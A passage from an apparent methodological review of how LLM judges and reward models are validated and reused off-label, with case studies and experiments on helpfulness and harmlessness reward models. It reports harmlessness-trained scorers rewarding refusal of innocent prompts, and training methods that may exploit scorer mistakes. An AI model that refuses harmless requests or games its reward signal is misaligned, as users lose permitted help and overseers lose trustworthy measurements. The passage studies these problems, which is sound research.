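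Judge use rose from under 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, but the data don't really support the conclusion that judges are replacing people. After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one.

The share of papers that compared a judge with people depends heavily on which papers go into the denominator:

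| Group of papers | Share that compared a judge with people |
|---|---|
| All 3,334 papers, 2020–2025 | under 8% |
| All papers from 2025 | 16% |
| The 679 papers that used a judge | 37.4% (254 papers) |
| The 433 papers that used both a judge and human evaluation | 58.7% (the same 254 papers) |

The percentages in the top two rows are shares of all papers, including those that used no judge. The 16% for 2025 is equivalent to about 35% of the papers that used a judge. That is close to the figure for the whole period, so as more papers have used judges, the proportion of those papers that check them has stayed about the same.

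Of the 425 papers without a comparison, 246 had no human evaluation. The other 179 had both human ratings and judge scores but didn't report how well the two agreed. In 76% of these, people and the judge had rated at least one of the same criteria, so a comparison would probably have taken very little extra work.

Some of these omissions are defensible. A team that takes over a published judge, prompt and dataset unchanged can reasonably cite the original validation, and the *Standards* call for new evidence only "if necessary". The survey would still count that paper as having no comparison. It is also hard to tell whether a paper contains a comparison. In a separate sample of 90 papers, two human readers agreed on this only 76% of the time, a Cohen's kappa of 0.45 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The 37.4% is therefore a rough figure, though the true one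 is very unlikely to be close to 100%.

In another respect, 37.4% is too high, because the published comparisons lean towards overall quality and correctness. In 70 hand-annotated papers, the median correlation between judges' scores and human ratings was moderately high for overall quality, but around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. A paper can therefore be among the 254 because its judge did well on overall quality, and still report unreliable fluency scores.

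Human ratings may be scarcest for safety. In dialogue research, Yang and colleagues found that helpfulness and non-toxicity were prominent among the criteria given to automated judges but not among those given to human raters.

### Metrics that nobody ties to a construct

The same survey includes a smaller study of automatic metrics, meaning formulas and trained models that score text without a judging prompt. Two annotators checked 183 mentions of such metrics in 50 papers, noting whether the paper named the criterion the metric was supposed to measure. Both found a named criterion for 21% of the mentions, while their separate counts were 28% and 36%. By their shared judgment, only 6% of the papers named a criterion for every metric they used.

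Papers stated a criterion least often for the most familiar metrics. They gave one in 12% of mentions of BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text. The figure was 11% for ROUGE, a similar metric common in summarisation, and zero for BERTScore and METEOR. Researchers who stated a criterion for BLEU named different ones, including coherence, retention of content, and relevance. One count of shared word sequences seems unlikely to measure all of these.

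This is the closest any of the surveys comes to observing off-label use, because it shows one score, BLEU, being used for several constructs. The finding doesn't carry over to automated judges, since a judging prompt usually names its criterion. Reward models are more like BLEU, because when a paper reports only "reward", readers have to guess which construct it stands for.

### Healthcare

Two reviews cover automated judges in healthcare, where a wrong score can have serious consequences. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) screened 11,727 records and kept 49 studies for *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*. Thirteen studies (26.5%) involved no human experts, and the rest involved a median of three.

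That seems better than the conference papers, but the measure is looser. An expert counted as involved if they wrote reference answers or looked over a sample of the judge's output afterwards, and neither necessarily shows how often the judge and the expert would give an answer the same score.

Tests for known biases were rarer, and 73.5% of the studies ran none. Three studies tested whether answer order affected the scores, and one tested for a preference for longer answers. No study tested whether the judge could distinguish a minor error from a life-threatening one, which seems a basic requirement for scoring medical safety.

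In 43 of the 49 studies the judge had no medical specialisation. Evidence that a general model grades everyday chat well doesn't establish that it is good enough for medical grading, though it may well be. Twenty-seven studies used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges. Li, Akhtar and colleagues point out that a judge from the same family as the system it grades can share that system's gaps in knowledge, so it may approve an error that neither model recognises.

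*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a more recent search and included 134 studies. Seven were from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026, so any habits this field has are very new.

Where researchers did compare judges with experts, the results were often good. Median agreement was 83% across 13 studies that reported simple agreement, and the median correlation was 0.69 across 13 that reported correlations, with a range from 0.40 to 0.94. These numbers come only from teams that ran a check and published it, so they probably overstate how well judges match experts across the field.

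Validation results can also depend on small choices. One judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with annotators when validating original medical concepts (a kappa of 0.78) but poorly when validating concepts the researchers had altered (0.24). A team that tested only the original concepts could have cited the high agreement as validation, even though it did not hold for the altered ones.

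### Languages other than English

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) began with a keyword search of the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, which found 650 papers whose titles or abstracts mention both language models and judging. Only 49 of them also mentioned several languages or "low-resource" ones, for which little data exists. The researchers read those 49 and found 33 that actually used a model as a judge, so their findings cover only those 33 papers.

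Twenty-three of the 33 papers (70%) compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight did neither. Three of those eight were judging text in low-resource languages, where independent evidence suggests judges are weakest. One study the survey cites found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

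The survey counted a paper as validating its judge if it did so in at least one language. In one of the 23 papers that met this standard, a team built a judge of dialogue coherence for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, because English ratings already existed. The judge's accuracy in the other four languages was unknown. The survey notes this limitation and concludes that the main problem was less a lack of validation than validation in the wrong languages.

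### Why missing validation is a different count

The five-language judge shows that a paper can pass a survey's test even when its evidence covers only some of the ways it uses the judge. The same can happen with the properties being scored, as when a team checks its judge on overall quality and then reports the judge's safety scores.

Conversely, a developer may build a judge to grade summaries for accuracy, use it only for that, and never compare its scores with human ratings. This is poor practice, but it is not off-label use. The 63% is therefore not an estimate of off-label use, or even an upper or lower limit on it. Missing checks do make undetected mismatches more likely, since comparing scores with human ratings of the property of interest is the most obvious way to find a mismatch.

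The surveys also focus on judges and contain little information about reward models. Only three of the 49 healthcare studies used a judge's scores to train another model, and the conference survey had no separate category for reward models.

### Two fields that rarely cite each other

Researchers who design evaluation metrics have long studied what a score means, and their work could help anyone reusing a reward model. Gehrmann tested whether this work reaches the people who build reward models. He took up to 300 papers per year from each field for 2021 to 2025, which yielded about 10,000 citations per field per year. He assigned the cited papers to fields by words in their titles and abstracts, such as "metric" for evaluation metrics and "reward" or "policy" for reward models.

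Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other reward-model papers. Citations between reward-model research and metrics research made up less than 10% of the total. The method is crude because it counts any paper that mentions a metric in its abstract as metrics research. But this error makes the fields look closer than they are, so it can't explain how rarely they cite each other. Gehrmann found too few papers on language-model judges to conclude much about them.

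The separation between research on metrics and research on reward models probably makes careless reuse more likely, because the two kinds of evaluator differ in ways that newcomers from the other field might not expect. Designers of metrics tend to aim at one narrow quality and define it so that other organisations can use the same score. A reward model has to score almost anything a chatbot might write, and its scores can mix the quality of a reply with the developer's policy on what to refuse. Gehrmann argues that reward models therefore transfer less well between organisations. A researcher used to off-the-shelf metrics could easily treat a reward model the same way.

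People who know only reward models overlook a different problem. Their benchmarks mostly test whether a model ranks the best response first, and Gehrmann notes that these benchmarks ignore calibration, meaning whether the size of a score can be trusted. A model can therefore do well on such a benchmark even if a cut-off at 1 would not separate safe replies from unsafe ones. Metric researchers have long worried about this kind of problem.

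However, apart from two small cross-tests, Gehrmann's evidence is about who cites whom. He doesn't claim that the separation between the two literatures causes off-label use, and nobody has tested whether teams that read both reuse evaluators more carefully.

### How to count off-label use

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that counts off-label use of evaluators or compares developers' stated uses for their models with how people use them. Such studies may exist elsewhere.

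Download figures are easy to find, but they measure only how widely a problem could spread. Tanwar and Atanasova report that HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, had over 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026, and that people had used it to train more than 501 public reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) treats downloads as a sign of adoption. In its pool of 27 models, the two most downloaded that were built specifically as reward models were Skywork-8B and ArmoRM-8B.

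These numbers don't show what anyone used the scores for. A nightly software test that downloads a model on every run adds about 30 downloads a month, while a company that downloads it once and uses it to filter a million replies adds one.

Calling a use off-label also requires knowing what the model was intended for. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed a standard document with sections for a model's primary intended uses and its out-of-scope uses. One of its examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". Many developers on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, now publish such cards, but *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites studies that found large differences in how they complete the section on intended use. Training data could substitute for a statement of intended use, but developers often don't disclose it either. *When Models Meet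 Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on the site that found training data disclosed for only 14% of them.

A feasible count would start with one popular, well-documented reward model, such as Skywork-8B. Researchers would record what its developers trained it to score, on what kinds of text, and what they tested. They would then search the full text of papers for the model's name, since some papers cite a model without using it and others use it without citing it properly. They could also search public code. The PeaTMOSS dataset already links shared models to the GitHub projects that use them.

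For every use, two people would independently record

- the property that the paper takes the score to measure,
- the kind of text the model scored,
- the decision that rested on the score, such as picking the best of several replies, applying a cut-off or reporting an average, and
- any evidence that the score suits that property, text and decision.

A use would count as off-label if it differed from the developers' description in any of the first three and had no evidence to support the change. Coders would need to check citations, because a paper might rely on someone else's published validation study.

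Many papers will probably not state what the score is taken to mean, so the count has to allow for that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 papers use the model. In 70 the use matches the developers' description, in 10 it departs from the description with evidence, in 40 it departs without evidence, and 80 don't give enough detail to tell. The share that departs without evidence is then between 20% (40 of 200) and 60% (120 of 200). If the 200 were a random sample from a much larger set, sampling error would add only about 5 or 6 percentage points either way to the 20%. Vague reporting would cause far more uncertainty than the small sample, so it would be worth writing to the researchers behind the 80 unclear papers before enlarging the sample.

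Language models could do much of the searching. Yang and colleagues spent about $50 on model use for their whole conference survey. But they found that converting the papers to plain text destroyed most of the tables. Human readers found about 14 individual comparisons between automated judges and people per paper, while the model found about four. Reward-model scores often appear in tables too, so people would still have to read the papers that the search turned up.

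The result would describe only one model and its public uses. Companies rarely publish how they filter replies, and less popular models may have worse documentation and more unusual uses. The method also suits reward models and safety classifiers better than general language-model judges. A general model was not built to measure any single property, so a survey of judges would instead trace a particular published prompt and the criterion its designers tested.

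## Case reports: evaluators used to score something else

Nobody has counted off-label use, but some papers describe their evaluators in enough detail for a reader to trace a score from the evaluator's training data to the conclusion that depends on it. Like a doctor's report on one patient, such a case can show that a problem occurs and how it arises, but not how often. Even a long list of cases would be a poor guide to frequency, because researchers are more likely to notice and write up the ones that went wrong.

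### One reward model with several labels

OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chat assistant, published a small reward model that other researchers have since used. According to *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024), it has 304 million parameters and learned from comparisons of summaries, answers to questions, responses to synthetic instructions, and the dialogues in HH-RLHF. Some of the choices in HH-RLHF are about harmlessness, so the model learned something about it, but those choices were mixed in with many others, and the model gives a single score for everything.

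Duan and colleagues used the OpenAssistant model to score both harmlessness and general quality. They wanted to train language models using only responses that people had labelled as harmful, because the preferred responses in public datasets are often harmful too. In an early figure, they used the model's scores to compare the "harmlessness" of preferred and rejected responses in HH-RLHF and found little difference. They describe the same model as a measure of "overall quality" in their list of metrics, but put it under "general harmlessness" in the appendix.

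The figure is weak evidence about harm. The OpenAssistant model was trained on the choices in HH-RLHF itself, many of which were about helpfulness. A small gap could mean that the preferred responses are nearly as harmful as the rejected ones, or only that people's choices in this dataset are hard to predict. Differences between prompts can also hide a gap. For a second dataset, Duan and colleagues report an average gap of about 0.28 points and a variance of 2.27 across all responses but only 0.49 among responses to the same prompt. If those figures describe the same reward model, as they seem to, most of the overlap between the two groups comes from differences between prompts, including any arbitrary offsets in their scores.

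A separate toxicity classifier also supports the paper's argument, flagging about 34% of the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. The paper's main result, that its method makes a model less harmful, is based on scores from a reward model trained on safety labels, comparisons by GPT-4, and ratings by two people of responses to 200 prompts.

The reported averages for 12 systems also allow a rough version of Campbell and Fiske's comparison. The OpenAssistant averages correlate 0.93 with the safety-trained model's harmlessness averages and −0.05 with the helpfulness averages (−0.36 without one extreme value), so the general model behaved much like a harmlessness model here. Twelve averages are not many, all the systems started from the same language model, and the prompts came from a safety dataset, where people's general preferences probably depend largely on safety. Still, the correlations support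 the label "general harmlessness" better than the training data does, so this may be an off-label use without a construct mismatch.

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, a September 2025 study of Meta's small language model OPT-350M, used the same OpenAssistant reward model as the only source of all three metrics it reported. The study compared the original OPT-350M with three further-trained versions. One learned to imitate the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, another learned from preferred and rejected pairs, and the last did both in turn. Each version answered 50 prompts that contained the word "kill", "murder" or "rape" and 50 ordinary requests for help.

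The author chose the OpenAssistant model because GPT-4 had usage limits, conventional classifiers tend to miss subtle harm, and the OpenAssistant model had learned from judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness. The last point is true but isn't enough for the study. Training on both kinds of judgment gives a model some information about each, but a user can't recover two separate measurements from one number.

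The study tried to do so with two cut-offs, which the author chose after inspecting sample responses. A response to a harmful prompt counted as harmless if it scored at least −3, and a response to an ordinary prompt counted as helpful if it scored above −2. Under these rules, the same response could never count as both harmful and helpful, because it would have to score below −3 and above −2. Clear, complete instructions for a poisoning would have to count as harmless or unhelpful.

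| Version of OPT-350M | Harmless, of 50 | Helpful, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | 11 |
| Imitation | 24 | 28 |
| Preference pairs | 18 | 23 |
| Imitation, then pairs | 22 | 33 |

The abstract concludes that the combined training did best on every metric, but imitation alone produced two more harmless responses than the combined training did. With 50 prompts, differences this small would be uncertain even if the scores measured safety perfectly. The gain in helpfulness is much larger, and helpfulness is closer to what the reward model learned to score. Part of the gain may still be an artefact, because the reward model and the trained versions all learned from HH-RLHF, and a response can score well by resembling the preferred responses in that dataset.

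### Scorers that are both target and metric

Researchers who train language models to balance several properties need a score for each one. Many experiments use the same kinds of public scorer for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, so a scorer can end up as both the training target and the final metric.

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, are a clear example. For each property j, their training objective starts from

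L_j(θ) = E[r_j(x, y) log p(y | x; θ)],

where r_j(x, y) is a public reward model's score, between 0 and 1, for response y to prompt x, and p(y | x; θ) is the probability that the language model gives that response. A response that scores 0.9 for harmlessness counts nine times as much in training as one that scores 0.1. The method trains several versions of a language model together, so that they strike different balances between the properties. In some experiments the team also added newly generated responses that had scored highly on at least one property. They followed earlier work in their choice of scorers and then used the same scorers to grade the finished models.

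The paper concludes that its method finds better trade-offs than rival methods. The comparison is fair in one respect, since the rival methods trained on the same scores. It supports the claim that the method is good at raising these scores, but gives much less support to the claim that the responses are more harmless, because a method that was better at exploiting the scorer's mistakes would also win.

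Using the harmlessness scorer here is circular, but it doesn't change the construct being measured. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses scorers of the same kind and describes them as GPT-2 models trained on the harmless and helpful parts of HH-RLHF. Scoring harmlessness with a model trained on judgments of harmlessness is roughly what its developers intended. An independent measure of harmlessness, the usual remedy for over-optimisation, would address the circularity, both here and when a safety judge is also used as a training reward.

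The experiment on summaries does seem to involve a change of construct. Mukherjee and colleagues balance "faithful" against "hallucination", and score "faithful" with a GPT-2 summarisation model. *Which Preferences to Train On?* uses what appears to be the same model, trained on people's choices between summaries, but treats its score as a measure of summary quality. It measures faithfulness with a separate detector, which penalises content that the original post doesn't support. Mukherjee and colleagues appear to use that detector too, under the name "hallucination".

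The labels change what the result means. A trade-off between faithfulness and avoiding hallucination would be strange, since for a summary they are nearly the same thing. But a summary can easily become more appealing and less faithful, because a writer can add appealing details that aren't in the source. Calling the score "summary quality" would fix the labeling problem, but keeping the scorer out of training would not.

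Humour scoring has both problems. The scorer is a classifier that labels text as humorous or not, and *Which Preferences to Train On?* acknowledges that using it as an objective "rewards brief, casual replies over long expository ones". Mukherjee and colleagues appear to have used the same classifier. Their method beat both rivals in all three comparisons of harmlessness and humour, which they consider a clear win, but some of that win may have come from shorter, more casual replies.

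These practices still appeared in new papers in 2026. *Which Preferences to Train On?*, from October, defines each objective by the reward model that scores it and uses the same fixed scorers for every method. This definition is at least explicit, so a reader can replace "harmlessness" with "this model's harmlessness score" throughout. *UniARM* (2026) calls its three public reward models "oracles", which suggests more authority than they have.

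Other papers have moved towards separate judges. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) has a language model, playing a late-night comedy writer, grade humour from 0 to 10. The judge is told to consider whether a joke is fresh, well timed and suited to the occasion, and to mark a reply down for lacking humour only where the user asked for humour or the context invites it. These criteria are much closer to what people usually mean by humour than a preference for short replies is. But the judge still isn't independent if its scores also guide the training.

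Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, avoid the circularity by training directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. In their safety experiments, two public models then score the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-5.1, told to prioritise harmlessness, compares them with responses from two rival methods. The public models' scores favoured the new method in every set-up, but GPT-5.1 gave it a win rate below 50% in at least six of 24 comparisons. The team's explanation is that, when training put more weight on harmlessness, their method gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, which counted against it under the judge's instructions. That is plausible, but anyone who saw only the public models' scores would have had no reason to look for an explanation.

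Adding another judge doesn't always make an evaluation independent. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) trained models on example answers instead of preferences. It used public reward models only to grade the results, and added comparisons by GPT-4. But GPT-4 had also written the example answers, so it was judging models trained to imitate it. It could have agreed with the reward models because it favoured its own style, not because the answers were better.

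### The judge that counted reports as errors

A contradiction judge is a language model that receives a list of facts and a text, and returns the facts that the text contradicts. Researchers use such judges to measure hallucination, which is when a model makes false or unsupported statements. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdrew the main claim of a June preprint because the judge used to support it may have measured something other than hallucination.

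The experiments used teams of three AI agents that planned a trip together. One wrote the itinerary, another handled bookings, and the third advised on matters such as the weather. Rodrigues planted errors in their instructions. The most important gave the booking agent the wrong destination and airport and told it to report them in every update. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another, called full broadcast, each agent received everything its teammates wrote. The June preprint reported that full broadcast raised the hallucination rate from 0.492 to 0.658. Rodrigues called this contamination, as if one agent's false belief had spread to the others.

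A re-run of the June design reproduced these rates, so the measurement was reliable, but the rates could include cases where the planner had made no mistake. Suppose the planner writes that the booking agent has chosen Lisbon, although the task says Barcelona. A judge that flags any incompatible statement will count this as a contradiction because it mentions the wrong destination, even though the planner has caught the error and kept the right city.

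This matters less when a judge reads text from a single model, because a model working alone seldom mentions a false value without asserting it. Messages within a team are a new kind of input because agents constantly quote and dispute each other's claims. The preprint defined its rate by what agents asserted, but the judge may never have checked whether an agent asserted a statement or merely reported it. The June runs kept only the judge's summaries, so nobody can check this now.

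#### Why the error did not average out

Take all the combinations of an agent's output and a fact. Let A be the share in which the output asserts a wrong value as its own, and R the share in which it only reports that someone else gave a wrong value. A judge that flags every contradiction measures A + R. Write B for broadcast and N for no messages. The difference between the two conditions is then

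(A_B + R_B) − (A_N + R_N) = (A_B − A_N) + (R_B − R_N).

Only A_B − A_N measures a difference in hallucination. An agent can report a teammate's error only if it has read about it, and broadcast lets it do so. R therefore rises with broadcast, which is what the experiment varies, and R_B − R_N biases the comparison. The judge's mistake would cancel if agents reported other agents' errors equally often in both conditions. More trials would reduce the noise from random mistakes unrelated to the condition, but they would not remove this bias.

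Rodrigues also calculated how large this bias could be. The planner and the adviser wrote five of the eight outputs that the judge scored in each trial. The wrong city affected two of the six facts, the destination and the airport. If all five outputs reported both wrong values without asserting either, the score would rise by 5/8 × 2/6, or about 0.208, even without contamination.

#### The re-score

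A later, unpublished version of the experiment saved the agents' full outputs. Its judge was GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, instructed to count any incompatible statement. With that judge, broadcast appeared to raise the hallucination rate by 0.265. Rodrigues then had three models, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, label how each output treated each fact, distinguishing wrong values the agent asserted from those it attributed to somebody else. Rescoring took 5,757 judge calls and cost $2.71.

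These are the results for teams built on Claude Haiku 4.5, with 25 trials without messages and 10 with broadcast:

| What the rate counts | No messages | Full broadcast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contradiction, original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| Any wrong value, new judges | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Wrong value asserted as the agent's own | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

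The apparent effect of broadcast came almost entirely from reports. The 95% confidence interval for the change in asserted errors runs from −0.046 to +0.004, which excludes an increase anywhere near 0.265. The planner and adviser wrote 50 of the outputs under broadcast. The new judges found that the agent attributed the wrong destination to another source in 49 of them and gave the right destination in the other. On the destination and the airport, these reports raised the score by 0.204, almost the maximum of 0.208.

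Using a more capable judge with the same question would not have solved the problem. When Rodrigues counted every wrong value that the new judges found, the original effect largely reappeared. The original question also hid an improvement. The booking agent asserted the wrong destination in 96% of its outputs without messages but in 80% with broadcast, and in the rest it reported the conflict. A contradiction judge flags both kinds of output, so its score did not change. A developer who used this score to choose between agents would favour those that did not report their teammates' mistakes.

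The new labels also warrant caution. There were no human labels to check them against, and the agreement among the three judges (a kappa of 0.76) is evidence of reliability, which the original measurement also had. The asserted rate rose when Rodrigues planted errors, but 97% of that rise in the travel task came from the booking agent, whose instructions required it to state wrong values, so the rise doesn't establish that the judges would notice a teammate quietly adopting a wrong value. On the other hand, Rodrigues had fixed the analysis plan before the first call and had expected a small positive effect of 0.07 or 0.08, so the near-zero result was a surprise.

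The results of new trials in November were less clear. With 40 trials per condition and Claude models as both agents and judges, broadcast lowered the asserted rate by 0.051 if two judges had to agree on an error, but raised it by 0.016 if one was enough. So a little contamination may be real, at least for some agents. In the re-scored runs with Llama agents, two of 40 teammate outputs also asserted the wrong destination. The mention-based rate rose under either rule, and it still rose after Rodrigues removed the instructions that invited agents to report conflicts.

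The two measures diverged more for teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents (16 trials per condition) than for the Haiku teams. By Opus 5.5's own labels, broadcast cut the asserted rate from 0.156 to 0.018, while the rate based on mentions rose from 0.345 to 0.573. Labels from Claude Fable 5.1, the other judge, showed the same pattern. A researcher using only a contradiction judge would have concluded that sharing messages made these teams less accurate, when it probably made them more accurate.

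## Experiments with helpfulness and harmlessness reward models

The published cases differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much of an odd result comes from the evaluator's training labels. For a cleaner test, Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models that differed only in their labels, then tested every model on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Scoring harmlessness with one of their helpfulness models is a deliberate off-label use.

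### One dataset, three sets of labels

HH-RLHF has a helpful part, in which people chose the more helpful of two responses, and a harmless part, in which they chose the less harmful one. Tanwar and Atanasova trained one reward model on the helpful part, one on the harmless part and a "mixed" one on both. They did this for six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from the SmolLM2 family, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 54 reward models.

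The usual check, which tests models on held-out comparisons of the kind they learned from, would not have revealed a problem. The helpfulness models matched 69% to 75% of people's choices and the harmlessness models 70% to 74%, about as well as the InstructGPT reward models matched their own labelers.

The new tests came from three public benchmarks for reward models. RewardBench and RM-Bench compare responses in pairs, one good and one bad, so a model that scored at random would choose correctly 50% of the time. RewardBench 2 normally has four responses per prompt, only one of them right, which puts chance at 25%. All the comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constants in reward-model scores cancel.

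### Scores far below chance

These are some of the safety results, averaged over the 18 models of each kind. XSTest contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that only look alarming, such as a harmless question containing a violent word.

| Test | Right choice | Chance | Helpfulness models | Harmlessness models | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, dangerous requests | Refusal | 50% | 0.22% | 95.78% | 41.56% |
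| RewardBench, offensive requests | Refusal | 50% | 18.67% | 99.00% | 87.00% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | Refusal | 50% | 11.51% | 98.67% | 86.08% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts | Answer | 50% | 91.36% | 5.76% | 63.91% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | Best of four | 25% | 11.09% | 69.68% | 33.41% |

The 0.22% accuracy is four correct choices out of 1,800, from 18 models that each scored 100 pairs. A model that could not tell refusals from answers would choose at random, and its accuracy on 100 pairs would nearly always fall between 35% and 65%. To be wrong almost every time, a model has to distinguish refusals from answers very reliably and rank them in the wrong order, so reversing all the rankings would raise the accuracy to 99.78%.

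A score of 0% is therefore much worse than a score of 50% for someone using a reward model to measure a property it wasn't built for. A model that scores 50% is choosing at random, so a safety filter built on it would let through about half of what it should stop. A system that used one of these helpfulness models to pick the best of several replies would choose the dangerous reply whenever there was one.

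It would be a mistake to conclude that a helpfulness score with its sign flipped is a safety score. The two XSTest rows can be rewritten as the share of pairs in which the refusal got the higher score:

| Models | Unsafe prompts | Harmless prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 8.6% | 2.9 points |
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 94.2% | 4.4 points |
| Mixed | 86.1% | 36.1% | 50.0 points |

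The helpfulness models favoured answers and the harmlessness models favoured refusals, almost regardless of whether the prompt was dangerous. The harmlessness models appear to have learned to reward refusal rather than harmlessness. The harmless prompts reveal this difference. On a test made up only of dangerous requests, the two would be indistinguishable, and the 95.78% would look like excellent evidence of validity. A likely cause is that the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF consists largely of attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so it contains few cases in which refusing is the worse choice.

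Some experiments that balance several properties at once score harmlessness with a GPT-2 model trained on the harmless part of HH-RLHF, which is very close to what Tanwar and Atanasova built. Tanwar and Atanasova's largest GPT-2 harmlessness models ranked the answer first for only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. A training method that raises such a score may therefore be producing refusals to innocent questions rather than safer replies.

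### Where harmlessness training did better on helpfulness

The harmlessness models sometimes did better than the helpfulness models on tests of helpfulness, such as following instructions. LLMBar tests whether an evaluator can tell a response that follows an instruction from one that doesn't, and its four adversarial sets make the wrong response look attractive. On those sets, the harmlessness models chose correctly 64% to 74% of the time and the helpfulness models 21% to 41%, where chance is 50%. On a RewardBench 2 test of whether a response stays on topic, the harmlessness models scored 37% and the helpfulness models 21%, where chance is 25%. The harmlessness models were also slightly ahead on factual accuracy and on following precise instructions, but both kinds of model scored close to chance on those tests.

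Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against misleading responses. That may be right, but their results on ordinary helpfulness tests make other explanations hard to rule out, because the harmlessness models scored far lower than a robust judge of quality would. In the easiest AlpacaEval set, the right choice is an answer by GPT-4 Turbo and the wrong one comes from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. The harmlessness models chose GPT-4 Turbo's answer only 17.83% of the time, and they scored 15.85% on a harder set of the same type.

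Harmlessness training may have led the harmlessness models to give lower scores to long, eager or polished answers, which would explain both results. This would help them on pairs where the polished answer only looks better and hurt them on pairs where it is better. Scoring pairs matched for length and tone could test this. Under either explanation, the helpfulness models have a problem in their intended job, since on three of the four adversarial sets they scored the response that ignored the instruction higher in more than three quarters of the pairs.

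### What the neurons add

Tanwar and Atanasova also set to zero the activations of the 10% of neurons in each reward model that had the highest average activation on the relevant data. In the harmlessness models, this cut accuracy on harmlessness tests by an average of 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness models, it cut accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. They infer that these neurons support one property and suppress the other.

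A weaker preference could also explain these results, since almost every large change moved accuracy towards chance. In the harmlessness models, accuracy fell from 96% to 72% on dangerous requests and rose from 6% to 33% on XSTest's harmless prompts. Removing neurons that carry a strong preference weakens it, which automatically improves accuracy on tests where the preference was wrong. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that the scores bunched up around zero after the removal, which fits this explanation. The intervention therefore confirms that these neurons drive the scores, but it is weaker evidence that they suppress a separate ability to judge the other property.

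About half of the important neurons were the same in the helpfulness and harmlessness models, compared with 30% for random draws that took the same proportion from each layer. Setting these shared neurons to zero in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Removing the neurons that mattered for only one property lowered scores by about a point or less.

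Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the shared neurons carried something both properties need, such as whether a response makes sense. They copied the activations of these neurons from a helpfulness model into the mixed model, did the same from a harmlessness model, and compared the effects. They counted +1 when both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 when they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.5, compared with about +0.4 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tests, it was −0.04, compared with +0.09, and these values are too close to zero to draw much of a conclusion.

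In validity theory, this is evidence about response processes. It suggests that a mixed model's single score is hard to interpret because, on safety questions, the two kinds of training pull the same neurons in opposite directions. It doesn't give users a way to separate helpfulness from harmlessness in that score.

### Whether mixed training and size help

These results come from one dataset and from models that are very small by current standards, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Most reward models that people download are larger and were trained on mixed preference data, so the models trained on mixed data represent them better.

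Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise that mixed models often did worse than the specialists. They found that, of the pairs at least one specialist got right, the mixed models also got right an average of 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. This measure is rather harsh, because when one specialist nearly always favours refusals and the other nearly always favours answers, one of them will be right about almost any pair without either having judged the prompt. On XSTest, where a model has to favour refusals for some prompts and answers for others, the mixed models clearly did better than either specialist.

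Size mattered too, at least in the SmolLM2 family. These are average accuracies over the eight harmlessness tests:

| SmolLM2 parameters | Harmlessness models | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 69.3% | 50.7% |
| 360 million | 71.1% | 62.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 72.5% | 72.1% |

At 1.7 billion parameters, the mixed models also nearly matched the helpfulness models on helpfulness tests (57.7% against 58.3%). The GPT-2 models did not improve steadily with size, so the evidence for this trend comes from only three sizes of one model family. Increasing size did not correct the specialists' reversals. The largest SmolLM2 helpfulness models never ranked the refusal first for a dangerous request, and the largest harmlessness models ranked the answer first for only 4.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The reversals should persist if the labels cause them, because a more capable model learns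 the same labels more thoroughly.

#### A public model before and after harmlessness labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied two reward models from OpenAssistant, only the second of which was trained on HH-RLHF. The second appears to be the model that two of the case reports used to score harmlessness.

They had GPT-4 Turbo mark every text in HH-RLHF for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence, and then fitted the regression

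r(t) = α + Σ β_f · f(t) + ε,

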